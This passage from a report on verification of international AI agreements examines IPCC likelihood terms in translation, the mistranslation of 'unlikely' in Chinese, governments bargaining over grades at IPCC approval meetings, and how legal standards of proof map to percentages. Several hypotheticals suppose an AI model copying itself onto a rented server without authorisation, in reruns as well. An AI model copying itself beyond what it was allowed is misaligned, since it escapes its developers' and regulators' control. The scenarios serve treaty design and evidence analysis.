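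Suppose an AI treaty requires governments to suspend access to a model when a breach is "likely", and the Chinese text uses 可能 (*kěnéng*), the IPCC's Chinese term for "likely". In everyday Chinese the word can also mean "possible". The accuser could cite the Chinese text to argue for a low threshold and the developer the English text to argue for a higher one, and neither could dismiss the other's version as a translation. A threshold of 60% would be the same in all six languages.

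Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies to treaties, not breach findings, so the AI treaty or the body's own rules would have to say which version of a finding is authoritative. When the International Court of Justice delivers a judgment in both English and French, Article 39 of its Statute requires it to determine which text is authoritative. An AI inspectorate could do the same and choose the language in which its investigators had graded the evidence. That would settle a dispute between lawyers, but it would not help a minister or a newspaper reader who had seen only the translation.

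### Seventeen languages

The largest test of how people read the IPCC's terms in different languages appeared in 2014. Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries, using 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought each sentence was meant to convey, with a lower and an upper bound. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the sentences either with the IPCC's table of definitions or with the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

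The table gives the share of estimates that fell within the IPCC's ranges:

| Term | Words, with a separate table of definitions | Words and numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Average | 27% | 40% |

People in every sample showed the familiar tendency to read the terms as closer to 50% than intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Printing the numbers helped in every country and also made interpretations more similar across languages. That similarity may be the more important benefit for a multilateral finding, because governments can cope more easily with a public that reads every term a little too cautiously than with one public that takes a finding as an accusation and another that takes it as an acquittal.

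Even with the numbers in front of them, participants gave answers outside the official range 60% of the time. Budescu told SciDev.Net (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that some people may have let their own views of the climate influence their estimates, although the researchers had stressed that they were not asking for opinions.

Two Indian IPCC authors reacted differently to the proposal to print numbers every time. Shreekant Gupta, who helped to lead a chapter on risk and uncertainty, said the panel would do well to consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason for change, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing descriptions and none had "raised any serious objection". But people often don't notice that they interpret a word differently. Sherman Kent's colleagues didn't notice when they approved the phrase "a serious possibility".

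Local collaborators translated the study's survey and then translated it back into English, which exposes many mistakes. An inspectorate's official translation might not be as good. The IPCC's official Chinese translation, for example, has contained an error for years.

### "Unlikely" and "impossible"

The table below gives the IPCC's own translations of four terms. The Chinese terms come from Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021), *气候变化2021*, the official Chinese summary of the panel's 2021 report on the physical science. The others come from the IPCC's French (2023) and Spanish summaries of the same report, except the French for "unlikely", which comes from the previous assessment.

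| English | Probability | French | Spanish | Chinese | Literal sense of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | quasi-certain | prácticamente seguro | 几乎确定 | almost certain |
| Very likely | 90–100% | très probable | muy probable | 很可能 | very possible, very likely |
| Likely | 66–100% | probable | probable | 可能 | possible, likely |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | improbable | improbable | 不可能 | impossible |

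The French and Spanish terms can mislead readers when translated back into English. A journalist who translated a French finding word for word would call the breach "probable". The US intelligence directive defines "probable" as 55–80%, but the French author would have meant 66–100%.

The last Chinese term is wrong. Harris and colleagues found it in the IPCC's 2007 report and showed it to 84 psychology students at Shandong Normal University, 51% of whom took it to mean a probability of zero. The researchers suggested 不大可能, roughly "not very likely", but the 2021 summary still uses the old term. The summary describes its scale as consistent with the previous assessment. Consistency is normally useful in a fixed vocabulary, but here it may have helped to preserve the mistake.

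The error also puts the scale in the wrong order. The Chinese term for "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) is 几乎不可能, "almost impossible". Taken literally, an "almost impossible" event is slightly more probable than an "impossible" one, but on the IPCC's scale it is far less probable.

The mistranslated term appears in a finding that matters to governments. Allan and colleagues' summary describes warming above 2°C as "unlikely" in a low-emissions scenario. A literal reader of the Chinese version would conclude that warming can't exceed 2°C. Yet a table just above the sentence gives a "very likely" range of 1.3°C to 2.4°C for the end of the century in the same scenario.

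An inspectorate could make the same mistake with more immediate consequences. It might put the probability of a breach at 25% and call the breach "unlikely". The invented weights used earlier would still justify an inspection, but many Chinese readers would think investigators had cleared the developer and would wonder why anyone wanted to inspect it.

A translator need not copy the form of the English word. The IPCC's Japanese summary (2022), the Japan Meteorological Agency's version, renders "unlikely" as 可能性が低い, "the possibility is low". This avoids suggesting that the event can't happen, but it may leave a different impression from "unlikely", as "a small probability" does in English.

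### "Likely" and "about as likely as not"

Correcting the word for "unlikely" would not make the Chinese scale work. Harris and colleagues compared the Chinese students with 110 psychology students at University College London. Each student saw the terms one at a time, in random order, and gave the probability an expert would mean by each. The Chinese students' answers were on average about 20 percentage points away from 50%, and the British students' about 32. The researchers used their own translation of "unlikely" for this comparison, so the known mistake can't explain the gap.

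They then repeated the experiment with 80 people in London's Hyde Park and 105 in a park in Jinan, the capital of Shandong province. The biggest problem was again at the upper end of the scale:

| Term | IPCC definition (2007) | Median, Chinese students | Median, Jinan park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | over 99% | 86.5% | 80% |
| Very likely | over 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Likely | over 66% | 50% | 50% |

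Chinese readers found it hard to distinguish 可能 ("likely") from 或许可能 ("about as likely as not"), which is the same term with a word for "perhaps" in front. In both Chinese samples, the two terms had the same median estimate, although the IPCC's ranges for them meet only at 66%. If investigators put the probability of a breach at 70% and wrote 可能, the median Chinese reader would take it to mean 50%. Under the earlier weights, a 70% probability justifies suspending access to the model, but a 50% probability does not.

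The 2021 summary uses 可能 in both of its ordinary senses. In a graded finding it means a probability of at least 66%, but in the heading of the section on future climate it means only "possible". The summary italicizes graded terms so that readers can tell the difference. A newspaper quoting a graded finding might drop the italics, and listeners would not hear them if a minister read it aloud.

British readers were not very reliable either. Only 37% of the London students put all seven terms in the intended order, compared with 6% of the Chinese students. Among people surveyed in parks, the figures were 20% and 9%, and the Chinese readers did better than the British on "very unlikely". One woman in London was overheard saying she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

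Harris and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of the translation from those of the readers' culture. A better translation may exist, but they cite earlier research by Lau and Ranyard in which Chinese speakers produced fewer expressions of probability than English speakers and used 可能 for anything from 20% to 95%. That suggests some English terms may have no exact Chinese equivalent. Giving bilingual readers both versions could help separate the two effects. If the same person assigned different numbers to "likely" and 可能, the difference would be at least partly due to the words.

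The two experiments also left out the IPCC's table of definitions and used no sentences about the climate. Including them might have reduced the differences, though the researchers doubt it would have changed the main conclusion. The 24-country study, which included both, found the same shift towards 50%.

### When a word creates a duty

IAS 37, the international accounting standard on provisions, contains a closer equivalent to a treaty threshold. A company facing a lawsuit must generally record a liability if it will "probably" have to pay and can estimate the amount reliably. How an accountant interprets "probably" can therefore change the company's reported profit.

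In 1993, Davidson and Chrisman published a comparison of uncertainty expressions in different language versions of international accounting standards, and in 1994 they published a paper on translations of Canadian standards. A decade later, Doupnik and Richter studied how people in different countries and cultures interpret such expressions. Harris and colleagues conclude from this research that both translation and culture can produce differences in interpretation. Accountants are trained professionals applying a formal standard, so diplomats and lawyers reading a breach finding would probably have the same problem.

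IAS 37 reduces the translation problem by defining "probable" as "more likely than not". This sets the threshold at just over 50% and gives translators a comparison to reproduce instead of a shade of meaning. An AI treaty could define its trigger the same way, although a breach panel would estimate whether somebody had broken a rule, while accountants estimate whether a company will have to pay.

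### Making the number authoritative

Harris and colleagues recommend printing numbers alongside the words, because a numerical range needs no translation. A treaty could go further and make the number the official finding, with the word only as an explanation. If the English text read "unlikely (25%)" and the Chinese read "impossible (25%)", readers could see the error and would know to rely on the number.

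This would also protect the finding from competing definitions within one language. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several official scales, in which "likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the IPCC and 60–90% at NATO. A translator who used the wrong organisation's glossary could change the finding while translating every word correctly.

If the number were authoritative, translators could choose the word their readers associate with it. The definitions that Ho, Budescu and colleagues drew from Americans' everyday usage matched about 40% of British and Australian answers, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own, but all three countries are English-speaking. For a breach that was 70% likely, the Chinese medians suggest that 很可能 would fit better than 可能, although the IPCC uses 很可能 for "very likely". An accused developer might complain that the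 Chinese version was harsher than the English one, and the inspectorate could answer that both gave the same number.

Graded terms work in translation only if the numerical range appears in the same sentence. The IPCC's Chinese, French, Spanish and Japanese summaries give the ranges in a footnote near the beginning, so a reader who sees only a quoted sentence will miss them.

Even when confidence is given as a number, however, the description of the offence can change in translation. Translators of "a 70% probability that the model copied itself without authorisation" must still find words for "copied itself" and "authorisation", and a looser word for either would change the accusation even if the 70% stayed the same.

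Confidence levels have no numbers attached to fix their meaning across languages. "High confidence" translates easily into French as *degré de confiance élevé* and into Spanish as *nivel de confianza alto*, but if Chinese and French readers took the term to mean different things, no figure in the text would reveal the disagreement. Investigators could reduce the risk by stating the reason for their confidence level next to the label, because "half the logs are missing" is much easier to translate than "low confidence".

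## Whether governments bargain over the grade

Governments that have to approve a finding can deliberately change its grade. The best evidence comes from the IPCC, whose member governments go through the summary of each major report sentence by sentence, including the likelihood terms and confidence levels. Observers and participants have described several arguments over these terms in detail, though none concerned AI or whether a government had broken a rule.

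### How line-by-line approval works

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways of limiting emissions. Each produces a report of more than a thousand pages and a Summary for Policymakers of about 30. The formal rules for the summary are in the procedures of the IPCC (2013), and Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, describes how they work in practice:

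1. The group's co-chairs draft the summary with a team of authors, usually two from each chapter.
2. Experts and governments comment on a draft in writing, and governments comment again on the final version. The authors then have about two weeks to revise it.
3. Delegates and authors meet for about five days. The co-chairs put the text on a screen, and any government may object to any sentence.
4. If delegates can't agree on a sentence, a smaller group of delegates and authors tries to find a new wording and brings it back to the full meeting.
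5. Once the working group has approved the summary, the full panel of governments formally accepts it but can't change it.

The meeting aims for consensus, but a government that still disagrees can ask for a footnote recording its dissent. The authors judge whether each proposed change fits the underlying report. They can refuse changes that would mislead readers or compromise "the integrity of the science", according to QUNO, the Quaker office at the United Nations, which observes the meetings. They have less power to refuse deletions, because a summary can leave out a true sentence without contradicting the underlying report.

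Governments "accept" the chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject, but do not negotiate them line by line, as a fact sheet from the IPCC (2024) explains. The summary must be consistent with the chapters. After governments accept a chapter, its authors may make substantive changes only to bring it into line with the approved summary, and they must list those changes in writing.

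### "Discernible" in Madrid

In November 1995, delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid to approve the IPCC's summary of the physical science of climate change. The IPCC had no standard table of likelihood terms yet, so they argued over ordinary words. According to John Houghton, who co-chaired the meeting, the draft said, "The balance of evidence suggests human influence on global climate." Saudi Arabia argued that "balance of evidence" was far too strong. For more than an hour, delegates tried combinations of nouns, verbs and adjectives, including "appreciable", "detectable" and "measurable". Late in the debate, the UK delegate suggested "discernible". Delegates applauded, and the sentence was changed to say "a discernible human influence".

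Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted to change the opening of another sentence from "More convincing evidence" to "Some preliminary evidence". They said the draft chapter had used the word "preliminary". After an hour and a half, the meeting settled on "More convincing recent evidence", with a footnote recording the two countries' dissent, which they later asked to withdraw. The Independent's *Global warming is here, experts agree* instead attributed their objection to fear that governments would shift their economies away from crude oil.

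People who were there disagree about who won. Houghton thought the final text was clearer and more accurate than the draft. Kevin Trenberth, one of the lead authors, wrote in *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final (Fifth) Plenary* that in the last few hours "all of the wording was that of the Saudies", despite overwhelming support for alternatives. The interpreters had left at around 8 p.m., and by the end only about 30% of the countries remained. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Madrid 1995*, says the meeting gave in to the Saudis when it chose "balance" over the stronger "preponderance", although Houghton says the draft already used "balance".

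Trenberth's complaint is easier to check on a smaller point. He proposed the heading "Anthropogenic aerosols tend to mask global warming", meaning that particles from human pollution hide some of the warming. The approved heading, that they "tend to produce negative radiative forcings", is also true, but few ministers would understand it.

The authors then revised the chapter on human influence, as the meeting had asked. Several governments, including the United States, had pointed out that the chapter's opening summary did not quite match its conclusions. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, alleged in the *Wall Street Journal* that the authors had corrupted the review process. Houghton and two colleagues replied that the authors had followed the rules. A breach inquiry that let its investigators edit their evidence report after meeting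 governments would face the same charge, and the charge would be harder to dismiss if one of those governments was protecting the accused.

### Two meetings in 2007

By 2007 the IPCC was using calibrated language, so governments could argue about the grades themselves. The main record of the meetings is the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service whose writers are allowed to watch them.

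The Paris draft described human greenhouse gas emissions as "very likely" the cause of most of the recent warming. China and Saudi Arabia proposed "likely" instead, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *10th Session of the IPCC Working Group I (WGI)* (2007). China wanted the text to mention the uncertainty of climate models; the record doesn't include a reason for Saudi Arabia's proposal. Fourteen countries and the authors objected. The United States urged delegates not to reassess the scientists' work, and co-chair Susan Solomon noted that countries could state their disagreement in a footnote. "Very likely" stayed in the text, with a mild footnote that "consideration of remaining uncertainty is based on current methodologies".

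Two months later, in Brussels, the authors lost a similar argument. Their draft expressed "very high confidence" that regional climate changes were affecting many natural systems. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007) reports that China, supported by Saudi Arabia, wanted "high confidence" instead and said scientists in its delegation disagreed with the draft. The authors answered that several independent lines of evidence, each deserving high confidence, together justified very high confidence.

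The same reasoning would also matter in a breach inquiry. Suppose server logs, a witness and a payment record all point to a breach, and each would be four times as probable if the developer were guilty as if it were innocent. Starting from even odds, the probability of a breach is 80% with one piece of evidence, 94% with two and 98% with all three, provided the pieces are independent.

China did not give way. The authors registered a formal protest and asked for a footnote saying that they still had very high confidence in the statement. The United States suggested deleting the grade, and Japan supported the footnote. The approved summary contains neither the grade nor the footnote.

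This was an odd result for China, because the summary now stated without a qualifier that climate change was affecting many natural systems. Under the IPCC's later guidance, authors drop the qualifier when the evidence is overwhelming, so a reader could take the sentence as established fact. A missing grade can therefore mean either that the scientists had no doubt or that the governments couldn't agree.

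The table lists these and other disputes over grades at the two meetings:

| Draft finding | Objection | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Human emissions "very likely" caused most recent warming | China and Saudi Arabia wanted "likely" | "Very likely", with a footnote |
| Human activity "likely" had at least five times the sun's effect | China and Saudi Arabia said the confidence levels could not be compared | Deleted |
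| Abrupt change in a major ocean circulation "very unlikely" | Germany wanted "unlikely", because many studies omitted Greenland's meltwater | "Very unlikely" |
| Many natural systems affected, "very high confidence" | China and Saudi Arabia wanted "high" | No grade |
| Marine and freshwater life changing, "very high confidence" | China noted that two of three examples had only "high" | "High confidence" |
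| Water systems changing, "high confidence" | The United States wanted "emerging evidence" | A combination of both |
| Himalayan glaciers melting, with a confidence level | India wanted "medium" | No grade |
| Climate change impeding development goals, with a likelihood term | The United States questioned the term | "Could impede" |

Governments kept two of these eight grades and weakened or removed the other six. The last change also replaced a defined term with "could", which is as vague as "possible". At least one change went in the other direction, when delegates in Paris agreed to add that human activity had "very likely" caused the rise in methane.

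The record suggests that bargaining over grades in 2007 mostly pushed towards caution, but it covers only disputes, so it can't show how many grades passed unchallenged. Not every cautious change was political. China's point about marine life was a fair question about the evidence. China also questioned a claim that "more than 90%" of 29,000 data series were consistent with warming. After the authors explained the figures, the text became "more than 89%".

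China and Saudi Arabia applied pressure, and the Mail & Guardian reported that one participant told reporters in Brussels the United States was also pushing to tone down passages.

Studies that compare drafts with approved summaries have found that the text gets longer. Hughes cites work by Mach and others showing that it grew by 17% to 53% on average in the assessments of 2007 and 2013–14. The 2022 summary on limiting emissions grew from 31 pages to 53 at its approval meeting. Governments often add qualifications and findings they favour, and a minister is less likely to read a longer summary.

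### Calibrated language as a diplomatic tool

Jessica O'Reilly (2022), in *Uncertainty*, argues that some governments use calibrated language "cynically", to slow the approval of a report or to remove findings they dislike. Her main example is the approval of the 2021 summary on the physical science. Saudi Arabia first complained that parts of the draft used non-calibrated language, then repeatedly asked for numbers or defined terms and urged deletion where the authors couldn't supply them.

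The draft's headline sentence called human influence on the climate "unequivocal", and Saudi Arabia objected to the word. India said confidence levels differed between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. Co-chair Valérie Masson-Delmotte replied that the sentence was a statement of fact. Delegates kept "unequivocal" but applied it to the warming of "the atmosphere, ocean and land" instead of the whole "climate system". Saudi Arabia accepted this after a small editorial change. Narrowing the claim without making it less certain is probably the least harmful kind of compromise.

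In another exchange, Saudi Arabia wanted to call greenhouse gases the "main" cause of a warming trend because "dominant" was not a calibrated term. It also said that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely", not "very likely". But in the approved summary, 50% refers to the share of the warming that the gases caused, while "very likely" describes how sure the scientists are. A developer's lawyers could exploit a similar confusion between how often a model misbehaves and how certain investigators are that it did.

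Germany, by contrast, pushed for a stronger statement. It asked why the authors called it "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean instead of stating it as a fact. The authors refused to make the change because natural variability can hide the difference for a while.

O'Reilly also suggests that authors now use more confidence terms partly because they expect governments to ask for them. Some authors leave contentious findings out of the summary, as Janzwood had found in interviews with them. Comparing drafts with approved texts would miss these omissions because the findings never reach the draft.

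Accounts of the 2023 Synthesis Report, which summarized the assessment cycle, also differ. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reported that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, succeeded in weakening the report's message. IISD, the institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, wrote that no single delegation dominated the discussions. It also reported that the meeting ended 49 hours late, which raised concerns about inclusivity.

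### What governments give in return

Defenders of line-by-line approval usually argue that a government can't easily disown a finding it has approved. The climate case at the International Court of Justice supports this, because the participants accepted the panel's reports. Houghton believed that if the science had not survived the Madrid meeting, governments would have hesitated over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions.

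But approving a finding does not commit a government to act on it. A few months after the Madrid meeting, oil producers and other developing countries stopped a UN climate committee from agreeing on specific conclusions about the same report. In a breach case, a government might agree that a violation was "likely" and then oppose every response to it.

### When the accused is in the room

IPCC summaries seldom pass judgment on particular countries. They came close in 2014, when the draft summary on limiting emissions grouped countries by income. Hughes explains that these groups mattered because governments were negotiating who should cut emissions under a new agreement. Many rich countries wanted to reconsider the old division between developed and developing countries, while some developing countries with growing emissions wanted to keep it. When discussions over three days failed, the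 meeting deleted four figures and all the related paragraphs. Governments would surely fight harder over an accusation of breaching an AI prohibition than they did over these categories.

Suppose governments had to approve findings on AI red lines in the same way. Investigators put the probability that a developer broke the ban on self-copying at 85%, and the treaty suspends access to a model if the probability is at least 60%. On the seven-step ICD 203 scale, the finding is "very likely" (80–95%), a range entirely above the threshold. After four days of objections, the developer's home government offers to accept "likely". Other delegates may think one step is a small concession for a unanimous finding. But "likely" means 55–80%, so the developer can argue that the probability might be below 60%. Publishing a number would prevent that ambiguity, but it would also let governments bargain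 one percentage point at a time.

Governments cannot bargain a yes-or-no verdict down to a weaker grade, which is a real advantage if they must approve the text. Their diplomats could still replace "breach" with "serious concerns", and the delegates in Madrid spent hours on such wording even though they had no scale to bargain over. The accused's government could also refuse to agree to a verdict, as Russia did when it vetoed the renewal of the inquiry on Syria. A blocked verdict leaves the victims with nothing, but everyone can see that it was blocked, whereas a weakened grade may look like the investigators' honest opinion.

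Investigators would also find it harder than the IPCC's authors to resist bargaining. Climate scientists can cite published research that every delegation can read. Investigators may depend on confidential logs and anonymous witnesses, so other governments would struggle to tell a fair objection from a self-interested one. Many governments would also have little capacity to assess objections. More than half of the countries that have attended approvals of the IPCC's synthesis reports sent one delegate on average, according to Hughes. In the three working group approvals of 2021 and 2022, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions.

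It is safer for governments to negotiate the scale, the standard of proof and the thresholds before anyone is accused, and for investigators to decide each grade. International AI assessments are already published without line-by-line government approval. The accused could still comment on a draft, and the inspectorate could publish the comments with its replies, as the IPCC does for written reviews. Readers would then know who had asked for a lower grade and why. Governments could more easily disown a finding they had never approved, but the accused's government would probably disown it anyway.

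## Whether legal standards of proof can be given numbers

A deciding body that receives a graded finding has to compare it with a standard of proof. This is easy if the treaty states the standard as a percentage. But lawyers usually state standards in words, and the International Court of Justice attaches no figures to the words it uses. Someone would then have to convert a finding of "85%" into legal language, or the legal standard into a percentage.

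American lawyers commonly convert standards of proof into probabilities. An ordinary civil claim requires proof by a preponderance of the evidence, which means a probability above 50%. Some more serious matters require clear and convincing evidence, which lawyers often put at about 75%. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, often taken to mean 90% or more.

Dhami's *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* traces the theoretical figure of 90% to the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person does ten times as much harm as convicting a guilty one does good, the earlier formula H / (H + B) gives a minimum probability of 10/11, or about 91%. Someone who would rather free 99 guilty people than convict one innocent person needs 99%. The number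 depends on a moral judgment, so evidence cannot settle it.

### Asking the judges

In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), prosecutors in New York wanted a longer sentence for Daniel Fatico, who had pleaded guilty, because they believed he belonged to an organised crime family. Judge Jack Weinstein required "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence" of this, a standard slightly above "clear and convincing". He published his own estimates of the probability each standard of proof requires, along with those of ten judges in his district. In *Burdens of Proof*, McCauliff (1982) asked federal judges across the country similar questions, and 195 responded.

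| Standard of proof | Weinstein | Ten judges in his district | Federal judges, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | over 50% | 50–51% | 55% |
| Clear and convincing | over 70% | 60–75% | 75% |
| Clear, unequivocal and convincing | over 80% | 65–90% | not asked |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 95% or more | 76–95% | 90% |

The averages are close to the textbook figures, but the judges disagreed widely. In Weinstein's district, one judge put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 76%. Another put it at 85% but wanted 90% for "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence, which is supposed to be a lower standard. A third could not give a number for anything above preponderance.

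In McCauliff's survey, 21 of 171 judges put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 100%. One explained that zero reasonable doubt must remain. That is a fair reading of the phrase, but it doesn't give a probability of guilt. Weinstein also pointed out that a 100% standard would acquit everybody.

Judges disagree even about "more probable than not", which literally means above 50%. Of 174 judges surveyed, ten put it below 50% and 108 put it at exactly 50%, presumably meaning just above. They also rated "preponderance" about three points higher on average, although the two phrases have the same definition. The closest phrase in the survey to the chemical weapons investigators' "reasonable grounds" was "reasonable cause to believe", which averaged 41%, with answers from 10% to 100%. American judges use that phrase for a different purpose, so the figure can't be applied directly to an international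 inquiry, but the spread suggests that investigators could also disagree about what "reasonable grounds" means.

Many judges dislike putting numbers on standards of proof. The most common complaint in letters to McCauliff was that the standards call for qualitative judgments, so percentages mislead. One judge thought the only meaningful question was whether the factfinders were satisfied. Almost all the judges in an earlier survey said courts should not adopt percentages.

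Some American courts won't define reasonable doubt even in words. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) cite an Illinois rule that trial judges should not define it for the jury. Jurors may then apply a much lower standard of their own. The Legal Watchdog (2018), a blog by the researchers behind a mock-jury study, reports that nearly all participants voted guilty once they thought more than about 65% of the evidence favoured the prosecution. That figure is far below 90%, but it is only a rough guide because a share of the evidence is not a probability of guilt.

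At least one court has relied on a conversion of this kind. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* (2016) describes a Washington robbery case in which the only evidence against a juvenile was eyewitness testimony, and the level of certainty was "seven or eight" on a ten-point scale. The appeal court reversed the guilty finding by two votes to one. The majority relied partly on *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971), in which about a third of the judges surveyed put reasonable doubt at 100%, a third at 90% or 95%, and the rest at about 80%. The dissenting judge called quantifying the standard "a search for fool's gold". The judge had a point about the scale, because a "seven" on it need not mean 70%.

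### Law and the climate scale

Weiss (2003), in *Scientific Uncertainty and Science-Based Precaution*, matched legal standards of proof with degrees of scientific certainty. He was writing about environmental precaution, including disputes over hormones in beef, ozone depletion and climate change. Matching them this way can help a judge rank scientific claims by strength, even if nobody agrees on the percentages.

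*Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues, 2021) notes that scientists ordinarily demand 95% before they make a claim, while a civil claimant in the United States or Britain needs just over 50%. A victim of climate damage could therefore lose a case because the experts applied a stricter standard than the court required. The paper recommends that the IPCC routinely use "more likely than not", which the panel's 2010 guidance offers only as an additional term.

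Their best example is a 2019 assessment of tropical cyclones by eleven scientists. Using the 95% standard, the scientists had low confidence that humans had affected the intensity of cyclones in any ocean basin. When they asked instead where the balance of the same evidence pointed, ten of the eleven concluded that the strongest cyclones had become detectably more intense worldwide since the early 1980s, and eight concluded that human influence had contributed.

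Lloyd and colleagues accept that a lower standard of proof produces more false accusations, but they argue that the right balance of errors depends on the decision, and that scientists should ideally report what they can conclude at several levels of proof. For AI red lines, this supports publishing the probability of a breach and setting a separate threshold for each response, but it doesn't support declaring a breach of a grave prohibition at 51%.

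They also suggest that the IPCC's "medium confidence" is broadly equivalent to "more likely than not". This shortcut is risky because confidence isn't a probability. A panel might have medium confidence that a breach is unlikely, and a court using the shortcut could then convict the developer on a finding in its favour.

Likelihood terms are easier to match. The table shows the weakest term on each scale whose whole range meets a given threshold:

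| Threshold | IPCC term | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | More likely than not | Likely |
| 75% | Very likely | Very likely |
| 90% | Very likely | Almost certain |
| 95% | Extremely likely | Almost certain |

If the probability that a developer is guilty is 80%, the strongest IPCC term available is "likely", which starts at 66%. A deciding body that saw only the word couldn't tell that the finding passed a 75% threshold, which is another reason to print the percentage beside the word.

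### Two elements at 70% each

Most offences have more than one element. Say the ban on self-copying requires proof that the model copied itself onto the rented server and that no valid permission covered that server. Investigators judge each element 70% likely, and the two are independent. The probability that both are true is

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

A court that asks separately whether each element is above 50% will find a breach, even though the developer is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. Legal theorists call this the conjunction problem, and it gets worse as elements are added. Three independent elements at 70% each have a joint probability of only 34%, and each would need to be at about 79% for the joint probability to reach 50%.

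Investigators could solve this problem by making a single estimate for the whole accusation, as suggested for the chain of inquiries in Syria, but they would have to account for links between the elements. If there is a 70% probability that the model copied itself, and permission is missing in 90% of the cases in which it did, the combined probability is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%.

Edward Cheng, a law professor, offers a different solution in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (2013). He argues that courts should compare the accuser's account with each rival account, and not measure it against 50%. The example has four possible accounts:

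| Did the model copy itself? | Did a permission cover the server? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 49% |
| Yes | Yes | 21% |
| No | No | 21% |
| No | Yes | 9% |

The accuser's account, in the first row, is more than twice as probable as any other, so the accuser wins. This fits civil trials, where each side usually tells one story and the judge prefers one. But the three innocent accounts add up to 51%. When the result is a public finding that somebody crossed a red line, it seems wrong to ignore that total just because it is split among several accounts.

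Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, also law professors, avoid the multiplication. In their theory of relative plausibility, a factfinder compares the competing explanations as wholes, without assigning a number to each element. In a civil case, the side with the better explanation wins. In a criminal case, the factfinder convicts only if there is a plausible explanation of guilt and none of innocence. The judges in the Corfu Channel case reasoned in a similar way when they concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

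If Allen and Pardo are right, "70% likely" by itself is a poor basis for a legal decision. The finding body would also have to set out the rival explanations and the evidence that fits each, so that the deciding body could compare them.

### The gatecrasher at the rodeo

A probability can also pass the threshold and still seem insufficient. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. The organiser sues one spectator without any ticket records or witnesses. The probability that this man didn't pay is 50.1%, which is enough for a preponderance, but most people feel he should not lose on that evidence. The organiser could use the same argument to win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

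An AI inquiry could easily end up with this kind of evidence. Suppose investigators have lost the June log but can rerun the model, and it copies itself in 60% of the reruns. A breach in June is then "more likely than not", and the 60% is very precise, but nothing in the evidence shows what happened in June. The reruns are still better evidence than a count of spectators, because they concern the accused developer's own model. If a rule forbade releasing a model with this tendency, the reruns would also be direct evidence of a breach.

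Cheng replies to the rodeo puzzle by treating the two accounts, that the man paid and that he didn't, as equally probable at the start and asking which one the evidence fits better. The count of spectators would be the same whether or not he had paid, so it favours neither account, and the organiser loses. The equal starting point is the weak part of this reply, because few people would find the two accounts equally plausible if 990 of the 1,000 spectators had climbed the fence. Allen and Pardo say that the count does not support one explanation of this man's conduct over the other, because it contains nothing about him in particular.

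Courts do sometimes accept statistics about groups. Lloyd and colleagues explain that American claimants have proved the cause of an injury by showing that the defendant's conduct doubled the risk. On the usual assumptions, the probability that the conduct caused a given injury is

1 − 1/R,

where R is the factor by which the risk increased. Doubling the risk gives 50% and tripling it gives 67%. In such cases, though, the claimants also have to show what the defendant did. The statistics only connect the conduct to the harm, whereas in the rodeo case they have to prove the conduct itself.

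### What an IPCC probability measures

A threshold such as 90% assumes that the probability in a finding is the probability that the accusation is true. Dethier (2023) argues in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that IPCC likelihoods often aren't probabilities that a claim is true.

Some IPCC likelihoods come from classical statistics. The panel's 2013 report judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused between 0.5°C and 1.3°C of warming from 1951 to 2010, based on 90% confidence intervals from two studies. If scientists applied such a method many times, 90% of their intervals would contain the true value, but this doesn't mean that any particular interval has a 90% probability of containing it. Other IPCC likelihoods come from Bayesian statistics, in which researchers start with a prior probability for a hypothesis and update it on the evidence, which gives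 a probability for the hypothesis itself.

The difference between a significance level and a probability of guilt can decide a case. Suppose a test for unauthorised copying detects 80% of guilty developers and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. Inspectors use it on 200 developers, of whom 20 are guilty. It flags 16 guilty developers and nine innocent ones. A scientist could call each flag significant at the 95% level, but only 16 of the 25 flagged developers (64%) are guilty. A court that read the 95% as the probability of guilt would sanction developers who should have faced, at most, a suspension. Science's 95% and civil law's 50% are also less comparable than they seem, because only the 50% refers to the probability that a claim is true.

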